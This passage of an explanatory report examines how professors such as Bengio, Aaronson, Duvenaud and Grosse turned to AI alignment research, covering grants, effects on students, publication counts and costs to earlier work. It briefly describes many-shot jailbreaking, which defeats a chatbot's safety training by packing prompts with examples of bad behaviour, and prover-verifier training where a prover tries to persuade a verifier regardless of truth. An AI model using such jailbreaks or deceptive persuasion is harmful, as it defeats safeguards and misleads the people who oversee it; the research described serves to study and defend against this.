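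At the same costs and with no overhead, Microsoft's $25,000 would support one student for about seven months or one postdoc for about three and a half months, and probably for less time in New York. A group could more sensibly spend it on conference travel or access to commercial models.

At UT Austin's rates, supporting a doctoral student for five years costs roughly $230,000, and even the large grant doesn't last that long. A student who joined Aaronson's group in the grant's first year would need a renewal, a fellowship or teaching to cover the last two years. CIFAR's one-year awards can help a current student, but an advisor couldn't safely rely on them to admit a new one.

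### Did the money lead or follow?

In the best-documented cases, the professors turned first and the grants came later.

| Professor | First clear move toward alignment | Later funding |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman | 2021 to 2022 | Microsoft's gift to the NYU group, 2026 |
| Aaronson | June 2022 | Open Philanthropy grant, 2025 |
| Bengio | First half of 2023 | About $30 million for LawZero, 2025 |
| Grosse | By 2023 | Schmidt Sciences fellowship, 2024 |

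The gaps are too long for these grants to have caused the professors to turn to alignment research. But the table may be missing earlier support, especially for Bowman, who was hiring researchers for the NYU group by early 2023 and must have had some way to pay them.

AI companies also helped before the foundations did. Aaronson spent his leave at OpenAI, Bowman went to Anthropic, and Grosse used Anthropic's models for his work on influence functions. The companies presumably paid at least part of the professors' salaries. A year in industry let a professor try the new subject without first getting a grant or asking students to depend on it.

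Professors who already wanted to switch to alignment research would also have found it easier knowing that a funder might pay for their students. In 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.11 million over three years for Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, to fund students working on subjects such as robustness and learning human values, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. In a 2022 post, Bowman told interested colleagues that grants were available.

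For less famous professors, funding may well have come before their interest in alignment. OpenAI designed its fast grants to attract people who had never worked on alignment, and Bergemann and Morris, who have had long careers in economics, now also have an alignment project. The British program turned down more than 700 applications. Some were surely weak, and some came from people already in the field, but the number suggests that by 2025 many more researchers wanted to do this work than funders could support. But a grant for a single project doesn't amount to a change of field, and a professor who applied only because the money was available could leave when it ran out.

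### Who sets the agenda?

Most of this money comes from a few sources. Coefficient Giving supported Aaronson, AHOI, the Stanford and MIT projects, and part of the NSF program. Eric Schmidt or his philanthropy supported Grosse, OpenAI's fast grants, and the British fund, and researchers now get access to the Center for AI Safety's cluster through a Schmidt grant. A professor whom both funders turn down has a much harder time getting funded. Neither funder has to tell professors what to study, because they read the calls for proposals, propose work that fits, and need a renewal two or three years later.

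AI companies have a more direct interest in the results. OpenAI gave the British fund $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund's total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers. OpenAI says the money is for research on reducing the risks from misaligned AI. That research is useful, but it is mostly based on the assumption that companies will keep building more capable systems. A professor who thought they should stop might reasonably doubt that a company would want to fund the case for stopping. Grosse has even closer ties to the industry, since he works on Anthropic's alignment team while holding his chair in Toronto.

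The funders' terms leave professors a lot of freedom. Aaronson's grant specifies a research area rather than particular theorems to prove, and Microsoft's gift has no restrictions. In Britain, outside experts and a board assessed the full proposals and approved LawZero's, even though Bengio argues that the companies' whole approach to building AI is dangerous. NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking any part in proposals to the program those organizations helped fund.

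Public money was not dependable either. NSF's safety program had two deadlines, the second in January 2024, and the agency has since archived the call. Then the federal government tried to cap what it pays universities for overhead at 15 percent. When the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced its new policy, Daniel Jaffe, UT Austin's vice president for research, told colleagues that the university was still working out the effect on its budget for research support. Granted AI's *The 15% Overhead Cap Is Dead*, a company blog post, reports that the federal caps never took effect but that 14 months of uncertainty led some universities to pause hiring. Private grants probably looked safer, but the cap that universities fought was still higher than the 10 percent that Coefficient Giving and OpenAI allow. Universities can afford a few grants on those terms partly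 because federal grants pay more of the overhead, so private safety research still relies on public funding.

The freedom in these grants answers the charge that funders dictate results. The worry about selection remains, because funders still choose whom to support, even when they let a researcher like Aaronson choose his own theorems. More independent funders would help, and the British, Canadian and New York programs are a start. In the United States, Granted AI described plans for a 2026 program, run jointly by NSF and the military research agency DARPA, that would give universities about $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year.

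## How did an advisor's turn change what students worked on?

An advisor who turns to alignment can influence students by choosing whom to admit and which projects to fund, writing papers with them, and introducing them to people outside the university. All of this happened in the Toronto and Austin labs. But some students were working on safety before their advisors announced a change, and Aaronson followed a former student into alignment.

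### Who applies and who gets in

A professor's announcement can affect what students learn before they apply. After Aaronson invited applicants to his alignment group in 2025, a master's student asked in a comment on Aaronson's blog what experience would make a strong candidate for interpretability research, and how to choose studies and projects to match.

In a November 2023 note on his page *How to join my research group*, Duvenaud told applicants that he was now working on problems related to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks). His examples were how developers of the largest models could coordinate, how to govern AI and preserve human values in the long run, and what might lead AI systems to deceive people. He wrote that he loved his earlier work, such as neural networks based on stochastic differential equations, and hoped to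 get back to it someday, but didn't plan to spend much time on it soon unless it helped with the new problems.

Duvenaud usually takes about one graduate student a year, so only about three would have joined his lab between the note and December 2026. Nearly everyone he admits has already done closely related research, which he concedes partly defeats the purpose of graduate school. If he applied the same standard to his new subject, these students would already have done some safety research when they arrived, and his turn would have let them continue that work rather than led them to start it.

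Before starting a doctorate with Grosse, Max Kaufmann was on the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute and started its team on language-model agents. Kaufmann's interest in safety therefore didn't come from Grosse's turn to alignment, though that turn may well be why Kaufmann chose the lab.

A lab could change its subject completely over five or six years just by admitting students interested in the new one, even if no student changed their mind about what to work on. Bengio gave up that option when he stopped taking new students.

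### Which projects have money

In 2025 Aaronson had money for students who wanted to work on alignment, but cuts at the NSF made him unsure he would get the quantum grants he had applied for. He noted that the agency had just halved the number of graduate fellowships it awarded. This gave students who liked both subjects a practical reason to choose alignment.

Grosse's fellowship from Schmidt Sciences is also tied to an alignment project. Duvenaud seems to have relied more on chairs, which usually support a professor's research in general. His June 2026 CV lists a 500,000 Canadian dollar chair in technology and society, awarded in 2024, and a 750,000 dollar renewal of his CIFAR chair in 2026. He also holds a Canada Research Chair in Generative Models, his old subject.

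Students with their own scholarships depend less on their advisor's grants. Dami Choi, whom Duvenaud advised jointly with Chris Maddison, and Grosse's student Cem Anil both held NSERC doctoral scholarships from 2020 to 2023. Choi also had an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship from 2020, so a major funder of AI safety was supporting Choi about three years before Duvenaud turned to alignment. Choi and Anil are the two best-documented students who moved to safety partway through a doctorate, and both probably had more freedom to do so than a student paid from an advisor's project grants.

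### Papers that students and advisors wrote together

Juhan Bae, Grosse's other student on the influence-function project, hardly had to change subject. He had already been developing the methods that Grosse put to a new use when he turned to alignment. In his 2023 talk, Grosse said the work at Anthropic "relies heavily" on Bae's doctoral research.

Bae then kept improving influence functions, which ignore the path that training took and can go wrong when many different settings of a network fit the data equally well. Unrolling avoids these problems by following an example's effect through the individual steps of training, but it is hard to do for large models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, by Bae, Lin and colleagues, connected the two approaches. A student could have written the same paper in a lab with no interest in safety, because tracing a model's behavior to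 its data is also useful for ordinary debugging.

Choi's research topics changed more. Choi's papers from 2019 compared optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network during training, and studied a way to speed up training when the computer can't load data fast enough. Choi's 2023 paper with Shavit and Duvenaud, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied how an outside inspector could check a developer's claims about how it had trained a model.

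Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol in which a developer has to convince a verifier that particular data produced a model. If a government banned training on certain dangerous material, such a protocol could help check a developer's claim that it had complied, which is hard to do from the finished model alone because it is only a long list of numbers. The verifier can use checkpoints, copies of the network that the developer saved during training. The protocol could also reveal how much data and computing the developer had used. In experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat. Someone who had spent years studying how training changes a network was well prepared for this work, even though its purpose was new.

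Choi and Duvenaud seem to have turned to safety research at about the same time, so it is hard to say that the student followed the advisor. The paper was public by July 2023, so work on it must have begun earlier, and Choi presented it to a safety group in Edinburgh in August. Duvenaud had joined Anthropic only in June, and he didn't post his note to applicants until November. The idea may also have come partly from outside Toronto, since Yonadav Shavit of Harvard was joint first author with Choi.

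Choi also kept working on optimization. From September 2022 to February 2023, Choi worked at Google on training a model for several tasks when some have much more data than others. The resulting paper appeared at the same 2023 conference as the verification paper.

### Introductions outside the university

Bae and Anil worked at Anthropic alongside Grosse. Access to a company's models and training data can matter more to a doctoral student than advice. Anil has since finished the doctorate and joined Anthropic's alignment science team.

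While at Anthropic, Anil led a study of many-shot jailbreaking, a way to defeat a chatbot's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of bad behavior. The attack became predictably more effective as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. The study's co-authors included Grosse, Duvenaud and Bowman, so a student from Toronto was working with three professors who had turned to alignment, one of them from another university. But Anil had already spent a year on language models at Google and might have reached Anthropic without Grosse's help.

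Duvenaud led a team of five at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024. He has since become a scientific advisor to LawZero and to Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. He also offers projects through the MATS mentoring program. According to the MATS page *David Duvenaud*, he now works mainly on how to keep governments and other institutions serving human interests after AGI. Much of his advising and mentoring is for people outside his lab, so his turn to alignment may have influenced more newcomers through MATS than through the University of Toronto.

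Choi left by a different route, spending the first half of 2024 on the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, an AI safety research center, and then joining Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and evaluates AI systems. Duvenaud may have helped, but Choi's CV doesn't indicate that he did.

### When the student turned first

Aaronson wrote in 2022 that students traditionally follow their professors, but that he was following his student Paul Christiano. Christiano's undergraduate course project had become a joint paper with Aaronson on quantum money, a scheme for banknotes that the laws of physics make impossible to copy. Christiano then did a doctorate at Berkeley under Umesh Vazirani, Aaronson's own former advisor, while working part-time on AI safety. He later helped start OpenAI's safety group.

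Aaronson credits his former student Christiano with bringing ideas from complexity theory into alignment research, including through the work on debate and amplification. Christiano had therefore helped create a version of the subject that suited Aaronson's skills. The Austin students have since worked with Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in Toronto. Anil's résumé (January 2023) lists AI safety among the keywords for a project on "prover-verifier networks" that began in 2019, Anil's first year as a doctoral student. Anil worked on it with Grosse and two others. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented the results more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

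They trained two networks, a verifier and a more powerful prover, with competing aims. Training rewarded the verifier for choosing the correct answer to a problem, and the prover for getting the verifier to choose a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. They hoped the verifier would learn to accept only messages it could check, so that the prover would have to supply real evidence. On two algorithmic tasks, the verifier learned a rule that let it get reliable information from an untrusted prover. The rule still worked when the researchers stopped training the verifier and optimized the prover's messages directly to persuade it.

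In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, Grosse says he intends to focus on safety as much as he can without lowering the quality of his research. His list of the group's current and planned safety projects begins with prover-verifier games and also includes predicting how networks improve with size and understanding when a trained network might start pursuing goals of its own. Anil's résumé lists advisors for nearly every other university project but none for prover-verifier games. That could be an oversight, but it leaves open the possibility that Anil brought the subject to the lab. Anil also had a second advisor, Geoffrey Hinton, who began to warn publicly about AI's dangers in 2023, so Grosse wasn't the only senior influence.

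Krueger remembers students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors told them it was a waste of time. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning. Frustrated students were probably more likely than contented ones to seek him out, so we can't infer from his memory how common they were. But if there were many of them, an advisor's turn to alignment may have mattered most because it let students do what they already wanted.

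One student's account supports the idea that students had reasons of their own. In *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer*, Zhong describes moving in 2021 from language research to scalable oversight, which later became the main subject of Bowman's group. Zhong thought AI was becoming more dangerous, and also wanted to build systems that could do things people can't, in a way people could still verify. Zhong expected companies to make AI very capable without academic help, and thought it highly likely that within ten years they could automate 90 percent of the most capable experts' cognitive tasks.

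Zhong's other reason was competition with companies. When researchers measure success by a benchmark score, Zhong argued, a company can win by spending more on computing and data. In alignment, researchers still have to work out what to measure and how people can judge it, which leaves more room for a student with a small budget. A student could reach this conclusion in any lab. Zhong's essay doesn't mention an advisor, though one may still have had an influence.

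### What students published before and after

It's too early to compare theses, because a student who joined one of these labs in 2023 or 2024, after the professor's turn, would normally still be working on the doctorate in December 2026. Papers are a better guide for now. The table counts the papers on which three students who began before 2023 were first or joint first author.

| Student | Advisor | Papers led through 2022 | On safety | Papers led since 2023 | On safety |
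|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil | Grosse and Hinton | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Choi | Duvenaud and Maddison | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Jonathan Lorraine | Duvenaud | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The share of safety papers rose from one in ten to four in five, but Anil wrote three of the four later safety papers. Choi's two early papers date from around the start of the doctorate, and Lorraine's row includes only papers listed on Duvenaud's CV. With so few students, adding one more would change the result considerably.

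Duvenaud's publications changed more than his students' did. He published 25 refereed papers from 2019 through 2022. None was about the risks he now studies, although two explained why a model had made a particular prediction, which is interpretability in a broad sense. From 2023 to June 2026, he published nine, five of them about safety.

Of those five papers, only the verification paper had one of Duvenaud's known doctoral students as first author. Anil, who led another, was Grosse's student. Mrinank Sharma led two and Jan Kulveit led one, and both seem to have been outside collaborators. For one of Sharma's papers, the team examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, data that a student in Toronto could hardly have collected alone. Much of the shift toward safety in Duvenaud's list of papers came from people he met outside his lab, so the list alone doesn't show that his students made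 the same shift.

Duvenaud also continued to pursue his older interests. His homepage includes a 2023 paper on simulating molecules with quantum mechanics and a 2024 paper on training a model to estimate the gaps in its own knowledge. For the 2024 paper, the researchers trained a model to predict two independent answers to the same question and let it see the first before predicting the second. Suppose the model has to predict two flips of a coin. If it has learned that the coin is fair, seeing the first flip doesn't improve its prediction of the second. If the coin has either two heads or two tails and the model can't tell which, the first flip reveals the second. The more the first answer improves the model's second prediction, the larger the gap in its knowledge. This work continues Duvenaud's earlier research on probability, but some readers would call it safety research because it can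 also help people detect a model's wrong answers.

### Students who kept the old topic

Lorraine is the clearest case of a student who didn't switch to alignment. According to Lorraine's homepage, the doctorate under Duvenaud led to work on nested optimization, in which one optimization problem sits inside another. For example, finding the training settings that produce the best network requires training a network to test each group of settings. Lorraine now works on generative AI at Nvidia.

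Even so, Lorraine contributed to Bae's paper on tracing a model's behavior to its training data. In 2020, Lorraine, Paul Vicol and Duvenaud had used implicit differentiation to estimate how a trained network would change if its training settings were adjusted. Influence functions use the same mathematics to estimate the effect of changing the training data, so a student who kept working on the old topic could still help with the advisor's new research.

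No student in these cases is known to have changed advisors because of a pivot to alignment. This is weak evidence that none did, because a student who left unhappily has little reason to explain it on a homepage, and one who quit research may not have a homepage. Choi and Anil each had two advisors, which would have made it easier to stay with an old subject if one lost interest in it. A student whose only advisor had turned to alignment would have had to find someone else in the department willing to supervise a thesis on the old subject.

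### How far should a student move from an advisor's work?

*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines what usually happens to students who work close to their advisor's topics or far from them. It covers about half a million mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and combines a database of academic family trees with nearly 10 million papers published between 1960 and 2021.

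The topic distance between a mentor and a student is the average distance between the mentor's papers and the student's in a network of their papers. Two papers are linked if some other paper cites both, because papers cited together tend to be about related things. The distance between two papers is the smallest number of links between them. Suppose a mentor wrote paper A and a student wrote papers B and C. If one other paper cites both A and B, and another cites both B and C, but none cites both A and C, then B is one link from A and C is two links away, so the topic distance is 1.5.

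A topic is a cluster of closely linked papers. It is primary for the mentor if its share of the mentor's papers is above the median for that mentor's topics, and secondary if it isn't. A topic is new if only the student published on it.

Students whose research topics were a moderate distance from their mentors' had the most citations over their careers, while those who stayed very close or went very far had fewer. Xing and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured distance from the papers' text instead of citations, and when they controlled for factors such as the student's productivity and the mentor's own citations. Still, their full statistical model explained only 16 to 20 percent of the variation in students' impact, so topic distance accounts for at most a small part of it.

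Students had the least success in their mentors' primary topics. In all three fields, most students earned fewer citations than their mentors in both the primary and the secondary topics they shared. But in chemistry, about 37 percent did better than their mentor only in the secondary topics, compared with 1 percent only in the primary topics. The most successful students often began in a secondary topic and later added new ones.

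A student whose advisor has just turned to alignment may find more room to make a name in safety than in the advisor's established field. Only 5 of the 60 refereed papers on Duvenaud's CV are about safety, so it would probably count as one of his secondary topics. A student who stayed with neural differential equations would be competing with his best-known work.

However, Xing and colleagues don't distinguish between a secondary topic that a mentor has followed for thirty years and one the mentor took up last spring, when the mentor would still be learning it alongside the student. They also measure distance over whole careers, so a student who kept the old topic would appear close to the advisor even if the advisor had lost interest in it halfway through the student's thesis.

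Some of Xing and colleagues' other results are less encouraging for these students. Students who shared more collaborators with their mentor tended to have higher impact in all three fields, but an advisor new to alignment may have few to share there. Students whose mentors worked on many topics tended to have less impact, and the researchers suggest that very broad interests may leave a mentor with too little support to give each student.

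The main analysis covers scientists who began publishing before 1990 and had careers of at least 30 years, so it leaves out anyone who tried to become independent early, failed and left science. It also leaves out computer science, where a subject can change greatly during a single doctorate.

### Does it help to have a senior advisor?

Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, studied 250,838 pairs of advisors and doctoral students at 312 American universities. The students finished between 2006 and 2019 in five broad fields, one of which was mathematics and computing. The researchers called an advisor early-career if, for most of the student's doctorate, the advisor was within 10 years of their own PhD, mid-career if 10 to 20 years past it, and late-career if more than 20. They matched students on characteristics such as start date, earlier publications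 and university ranking.

Students of early-career advisors published slightly more than students of late-career advisors. During the doctorate, the gap was about 6 percent of the average output for their field and year. Early-career advisors' students also received more citations and had 27.5 percent higher odds of getting a faculty job in the US within five years. If 10 percent of late-career advisors' students got such jobs, about 12.4 percent of early-career advisors' students would. In mathematics and computing, the odds were 15.9 percent higher, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for what students had published.

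Senior advisors had more contacts to offer their students. Hong and colleagues checked whether graduates published without their advisor but with someone who had worked with both of them during the doctorate. In mathematics and computing, the odds of this were 24 percent higher for students of late-career advisors than for students of early-career advisors.

This measure defines career stage by the time since an advisor finished their PhD, regardless of when they took up their current subject. Duvenaud finished his in 2014, so he counts as early-career for Choi, who started in 2019, and as mid-career for anyone who started in 2024. Aaronson finished his in 2004, so he counts as late-career for a student who joins his alignment group now, even though he has worked on alignment only since 2022.

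A senior professor new to alignment could offer students a reputation and secure funding, and might also be excited about the subject and closely involved in the first projects. But the professor could also be busy and have contacts mostly in another field. Taking leave to work at a company may help with contacts. Within about a year of joining Anthropic, Duvenaud had written papers with many of its safety researchers. Choi wrote a 2024 paper with Anil and Grosse, without Duvenaud, on whether a model can piece together facts that developers have removed from its training data. Grosse had worked with Duvenaud for more than a decade, so an advisor's old contacts could still help a student in the new field.

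### Why these studies can't isolate a pivot

Hong and colleagues didn't record whether an advisor changed subject, and Xing and colleagues didn't compare students before and after such a change. In both studies, students and advisors also chose each other. If ambitious students prefer young professors, or confident ones move further from their mentors, those students might have done well anyway. Matching students on earlier publications helps, but it can't account for everything an advisor notices in an interview.

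A better test would follow students who were halfway through a doctorate when their advisor turned to alignment, since they had chosen the advisor for the old subject. Researchers could measure how much these students' topics changed and compare them with students of the same year and field whose advisors had not switched. The comparison is essential because many language researchers changed topics in response to ChatGPT, whatever their advisors did. Researchers would also have to include students who changed advisors or dropped out, which would require university records as well as publications.

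## What did the turn cost the earlier research program?

When an advisor turns to alignment, the earlier research program could lose student places, the advisor's time, grants, and progress on unfinished work, and the advisor could lose standing among former colleagues. Bengio's lab clearly lost student places, and he gave up other duties to make time for safety. Duvenaud largely left his old subject, though he was already publishing much less on it before ChatGPT. There is little evidence that Bengio, Duvenaud, or Aaronson lost grants or standing because of the change.

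### Student places and time in Montreal

Bengio founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and was its scientific director until March 2025. An old version of his Mila profile, from his time as director, lists almost 90 people as current students, including interns, visitors and collaborators. About 30 were doctoral students. If a doctorate takes five years, a group of 30 can take about six new students a year. Nearly a third of the doctoral students had another professor as their main supervisor and might have found a place without Bengio. By closing his lab to newcomers, he therefore removed roughly four to six doctoral places a year, though other professors in Montreal may have replaced some of them.

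Existing students could stay, so the lab didn't empty at once. In March 2025, Mila (2025) said he still supervised "dozens" of master's and doctoral students. A later version of the profile lists about 25 doctoral students. By late 2026, one version listed eight and the most recent listed three, all three of whom had another main supervisor. That is a fast decline given how long doctorates take. Most of these students may have graduated and some may have changed supervisors, but the profile doesn't show which.

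Mila mentioned the "dozens" when it announced that Bengio was stepping down as its scientific director. He explained that his safety work needed so much time that it was hard to combine with the job's administrative duties. That same week he also stepped down as scientific director of IVADO, a Montreal research consortium. IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025) gives the same reason. He stayed on as an advisor to both organizations and continued to co-lead IVADO's research group on AI safety and alignment.

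Aaron Courville took over on an interim basis at IVADO, and Laurent Charlin at Mila. In September, Mila appointed Hugo Larochelle, who had led Google's AI research lab in Montreal, as permanent director (Mila, 2025). Bengio had once been his academic supervisor, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. Mila went about five months without a permanent scientific director, which seems a modest disruption for an institute whose founder was stepping back.

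Much of the time Bengio freed went to LawZero, which he launched that June with more than 15 researchers, according to LawZero (2025). LawZero started inside Mila, which still helps operate it. In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he spent "basically all the time" on the Scientist AI, apart from his policy work. That leaves almost no time for his earlier research.

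### What happened to Bengio's unfinished research

Even so, the research has continued. Before his turn to safety, Bengio wrote on his blog that he had "rarely been as enthusiastic about a new research direction" as he was about generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object, such as a molecule, piece by piece, and learns to produce each possible object in proportion to its score. If one molecule scores 6 and another scores 2, the network should produce the first three times as often. An ordinary optimizer would look only for the highest score. A chemist would rather have a varied set of good candidates to test, because a predicted score may be wrong.

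The latest version of Bengio's Mila profile lists two new papers on GFlowNets. In one, he and his co-authors used the method to redesign part of an antibody, combining as many as 14 predicted properties. They produced roughly ten times as many distinct acceptable candidates per design as two existing methods, but the average candidate was of lower quality. Of the dozen recent papers on the profile, only about four are clearly about safety, while others cover climate models, climate policy and saving energy in buildings.

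This is consistent with what he told Wiblin. A senior professor can be named on a paper without spending many hours on it, and his co-authors probably did most of the work. The papers on climate and antibodies also fit his plan, which Snyder reported in 2023, to work on safe applications. His collaborators seem to have followed that plan while he devoted himself to the Scientist AI.

Bengio also carried his longest-running project into his safety work. For almost a decade he had tried to give neural networks what psychologists call "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning rather than quick intuition. His safety proposal, the Scientist AI, builds on those ideas. A fast predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, and for an unfamiliar or high-stakes question, the system can then reason through intermediate statements and possible causes before it answers.

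Bengio gave up the original purpose of his earlier work, which was to bring AI closer to human intelligence. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that he had come to doubt whether this goal fitted his values. From his point of view, leaving part of the work unfinished could be a benefit, though a colleague who thought the research harmless and useful would consider it a loss.

The turn was also emotionally difficult. Bengio wrote that seeing yourself as someone who does good makes it easier to enjoy your work, and that it is painful to think you may have contributed to something very destructive. On some days he wished he could brush such thoughts away. He told TIME that the realization was "very challenging psychologically".

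### Aaronson kept both subjects

Aaronson gave up much less. When he announced his alignment group, he was still applying for grants in quantum complexity theory, the study of which problems quantum computers could solve efficiently. The alignment grant doesn't seem to have replaced any quantum funding, and the NSF cuts that threatened his quantum research would have hurt a quantum group whether or not its leader worked on alignment.

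The grant may even have protected his wider research program. A theorist who can't get quantum grants might have to take fewer students, but Aaronson could at least fund some to work on alignment. They would learn much of the same mathematics and could later work on quantum problems.

His time is still limited, and he supervises each alignment student in time he could have given to a quantum student. But he can combine the subjects more easily than most professors could, because he uses the same skill in both. He told a reader that he had never been much of a software engineer. If theoretical computer science didn't help with alignment, he thought he could mainly offer moral philosophy and political advocacy.

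Duvenaud's funding also held up. His June 2026 CV lists about 2.05 million Canadian dollars in grants and awards from 2017 through 2022, or roughly 340,000 a year, and about 1.25 million from 2023 to June 2026, or roughly 365,000 a year. The comparison is crude because many awards last several years and a few large ones make up most of each total. He no longer receives the grants and gifts he once got from Nvidia, Samsung and Google, but the last of these came in 2019.

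### When Duvenaud's old subject faded

Before his turn to safety, Duvenaud worked mostly on probabilistic models, which describe how likely different outcomes are, and on neural differential equations. An ordinary neural network transforms its input in a fixed number of steps, called layers. A neural differential equation specifies how fast the network's internal state changes at each moment, and a standard equation solver calculates the final state. The solver can take more steps for accuracy or fewer for speed. Duvenaud and three co-authors introduced the method in a 2018 paper that won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

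Much work remained on the method. For example, these equations take more computation to solve as training goes on. In 2020, Duvenaud and his colleagues found a way to train networks toward equations that are easier to solve, with some loss of accuracy. They also extended the method to systems that change partly at random.

His CV lists 34 refereed papers from 2019 to June 2026. Here they are by main subject.

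| Year | Probabilistic models and differential equations | Training methods | Other earlier interests | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026, to June | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Duvenaud published 11 papers on probabilistic models and differential equations in 2019 and 2020, and three in 2021 and 2022. Researchers finish papers months before they appear, so the decline must have begun well before ChatGPT's release, and before he joined Anthropic in June 2023.

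The decline may be partly due to the departure of two productive collaborators, which would have reduced the lab's output even if Duvenaud's interests had not changed. Ricky Chen, Will Grathwohl or both co-wrote 12 of the 14 papers in that category from 2019 through 2022, and neither has appeared on any of Duvenaud's refereed papers since.

A professor would normally look for new students to continue the work, but in his 2023 note to applicants, Duvenaud asked for people interested in the risks of advanced AI. So his turn to safety probably didn't cause the decline in his earlier research, but it made a recovery less likely. He has published no refereed paper on differential equations since 2022.

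He pursued some of his older interests in a different form. In papers from 2024 and 2025, he worked with James Requeima, John Bronskill, Richard Turner and others on getting probabilistic predictions from language models. *LLM Processes*, the 2024 paper, showed how a user could give a model some numbers and a description of what they measure, and get back a range of likely values. Such descriptions were hard to include in earlier methods. He and Grosse, who had both turned to alignment, also still published together on an old subject, nested optimization, in a 2023 paper with two others.

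From August 2022 to April 2026, he also used his earlier expertise outside the university, advising Fable Therapeutics, a company he co-founded, on designing medicines with generative models. According to his CV, this work led to a candidate drug that is now in trials.

The table leaves out nine of Duvenaud's preprints and reports since 2023, at least five of them about safety, so it understates how far his interests have moved. The "Selected papers" on his homepage include some of these but leave out three of his 11 refereed papers from 2019. Counting only the homepage papers would make his earlier output look smaller and the later decline less steep. Some papers would also fit in more than one column of the table.

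### Standing among former colleagues

Duvenaud doesn't seem to have lost the respect of other computer scientists. CIFAR invited him to teach at its deep-learning summer school in 2024, although most of his later talks were about AI's effects on society. In 2025 he received a national award for early-career computer scientists, and that October he gave a talk in his own department's distinguished lecture series. CIFAR renewed his chair in 2026.

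A CV doesn't show the invitations and prizes a professor missed. Duvenaud did withdraw from one kind of service to his old field. Every year from 2017 through 2021, he was an area chair for at least one major machine-learning conference, helping to oversee the review of papers. He lists no such role after 2021. That change also came before ChatGPT, and he has since reviewed papers for one of those conferences again.

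Aaronson's announcement drew some criticism on his blog. One reader worried that theoretical computer scientists were competing with the success of practitioners and shaping their research to look important. Aaronson replied that theory had been central to progress in computing often enough, for example in creating modern cryptography, to make it worth trying in alignment. The reader questioned his choice of problems, but that is hardly evidence that he lost standing among theorists.

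In his essay, Bengio described strong disagreements among leading AI researchers who were otherwise rational and shared humanist values, and he called social media terribly polarizing. He suggested that everyone in the argument, himself included, consider whether psychological biases were affecting their judgment. Still, his new views don't seem to have lost him his colleagues' respect, since Mila kept him as an advisor and helped him start LawZero.

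Bengio, Aaronson and Duvenaud all had tenure and strong reputations before they turned to alignment research. A less famous professor might have had more to lose, so their experience is weak evidence of how colleagues treat a junior professor who does the same.

### What would have happened anyway

To measure what the earlier research program lost, we would need to know what these professors would have done if they had not turned to alignment. They could not simply have continued their 2019 research, because language models had changed the field. Many language researchers found that a general model could make years of specialized work obsolete.

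Bengio saw something similar happen to his work on deliberate reasoning. In his essay, he says he and others had argued that neural networks needed extra ingredients to reason well. Then OpenAI released GPT-4, which he thought had clearly made progress. He suspected that the progress came mostly from more computing power, longer training or better data rather than a fundamentally new design. If so, a professor who kept looking for the missing ingredients would have been competing with companies that could improve their models by spending more money.

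Bengio still thinks explicit reasoning can make AI more reliable, which is why it is part of the Scientist AI. Scale had not made his research pointless, but he would probably have had to rethink it even without his concern about safety. Duvenaud would probably also have tried language models for probabilistic prediction, since they can use information that his older models could not.

Leave at a company also took professors' time away from their earlier research, and this effect is easy to confuse with that of changing subject. Duvenaud's CV lists no invited talks between January 2023 and July 2024, a gap that covers most of his leave at Anthropic. A professor who took the same leave to work on better image generators would also have had less time for students and lectures. Bowman's students at NYU had to cope with both his absence and his new subject.

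Duvenaud's leave can't explain everything, because he did not return to his old subject afterward. Two of his three refereed papers from 2025 and 2026 were about safety. He had kept publishing on his usual subjects while he was a visiting researcher at Google from 2020 to 2022, so the change of subject seems to have affected his later work more than the company job did.

Bengio's safety work probably made him leave Mila's leadership sooner, since he specifically blamed the demands of that work. He had led the institute for nearly ten years, though, and might have wanted to hand it over soon anyway. Founding any organization would also have taken him away from his students.

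A fair comparison would match each of these professors with others who had similar records before 2020 but stayed with their subjects. If the labs of those who stayed also shrank and their lines of work also faded, the turn to alignment would have harmed the earlier research less than it appears.

### What the professors gained

LawZero gained the most money. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that LawZero would use the money for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. By April, it had raised only about $35 million from donors. Bengio would need billions to train a Scientist AI as large as the leading commercial models. Still, few university labs could hope for a commitment of this size.

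Bengio also gained a mathematical problem that excites him. He told Wiblin that his recent optimism came mostly from spending about eight months turning his intuitions into precise conditions under which an AI would be extremely unlikely to do harm of its own accord. Critics doubt that the conditions would hold in practice, or that he can finish in time to influence AI companies.

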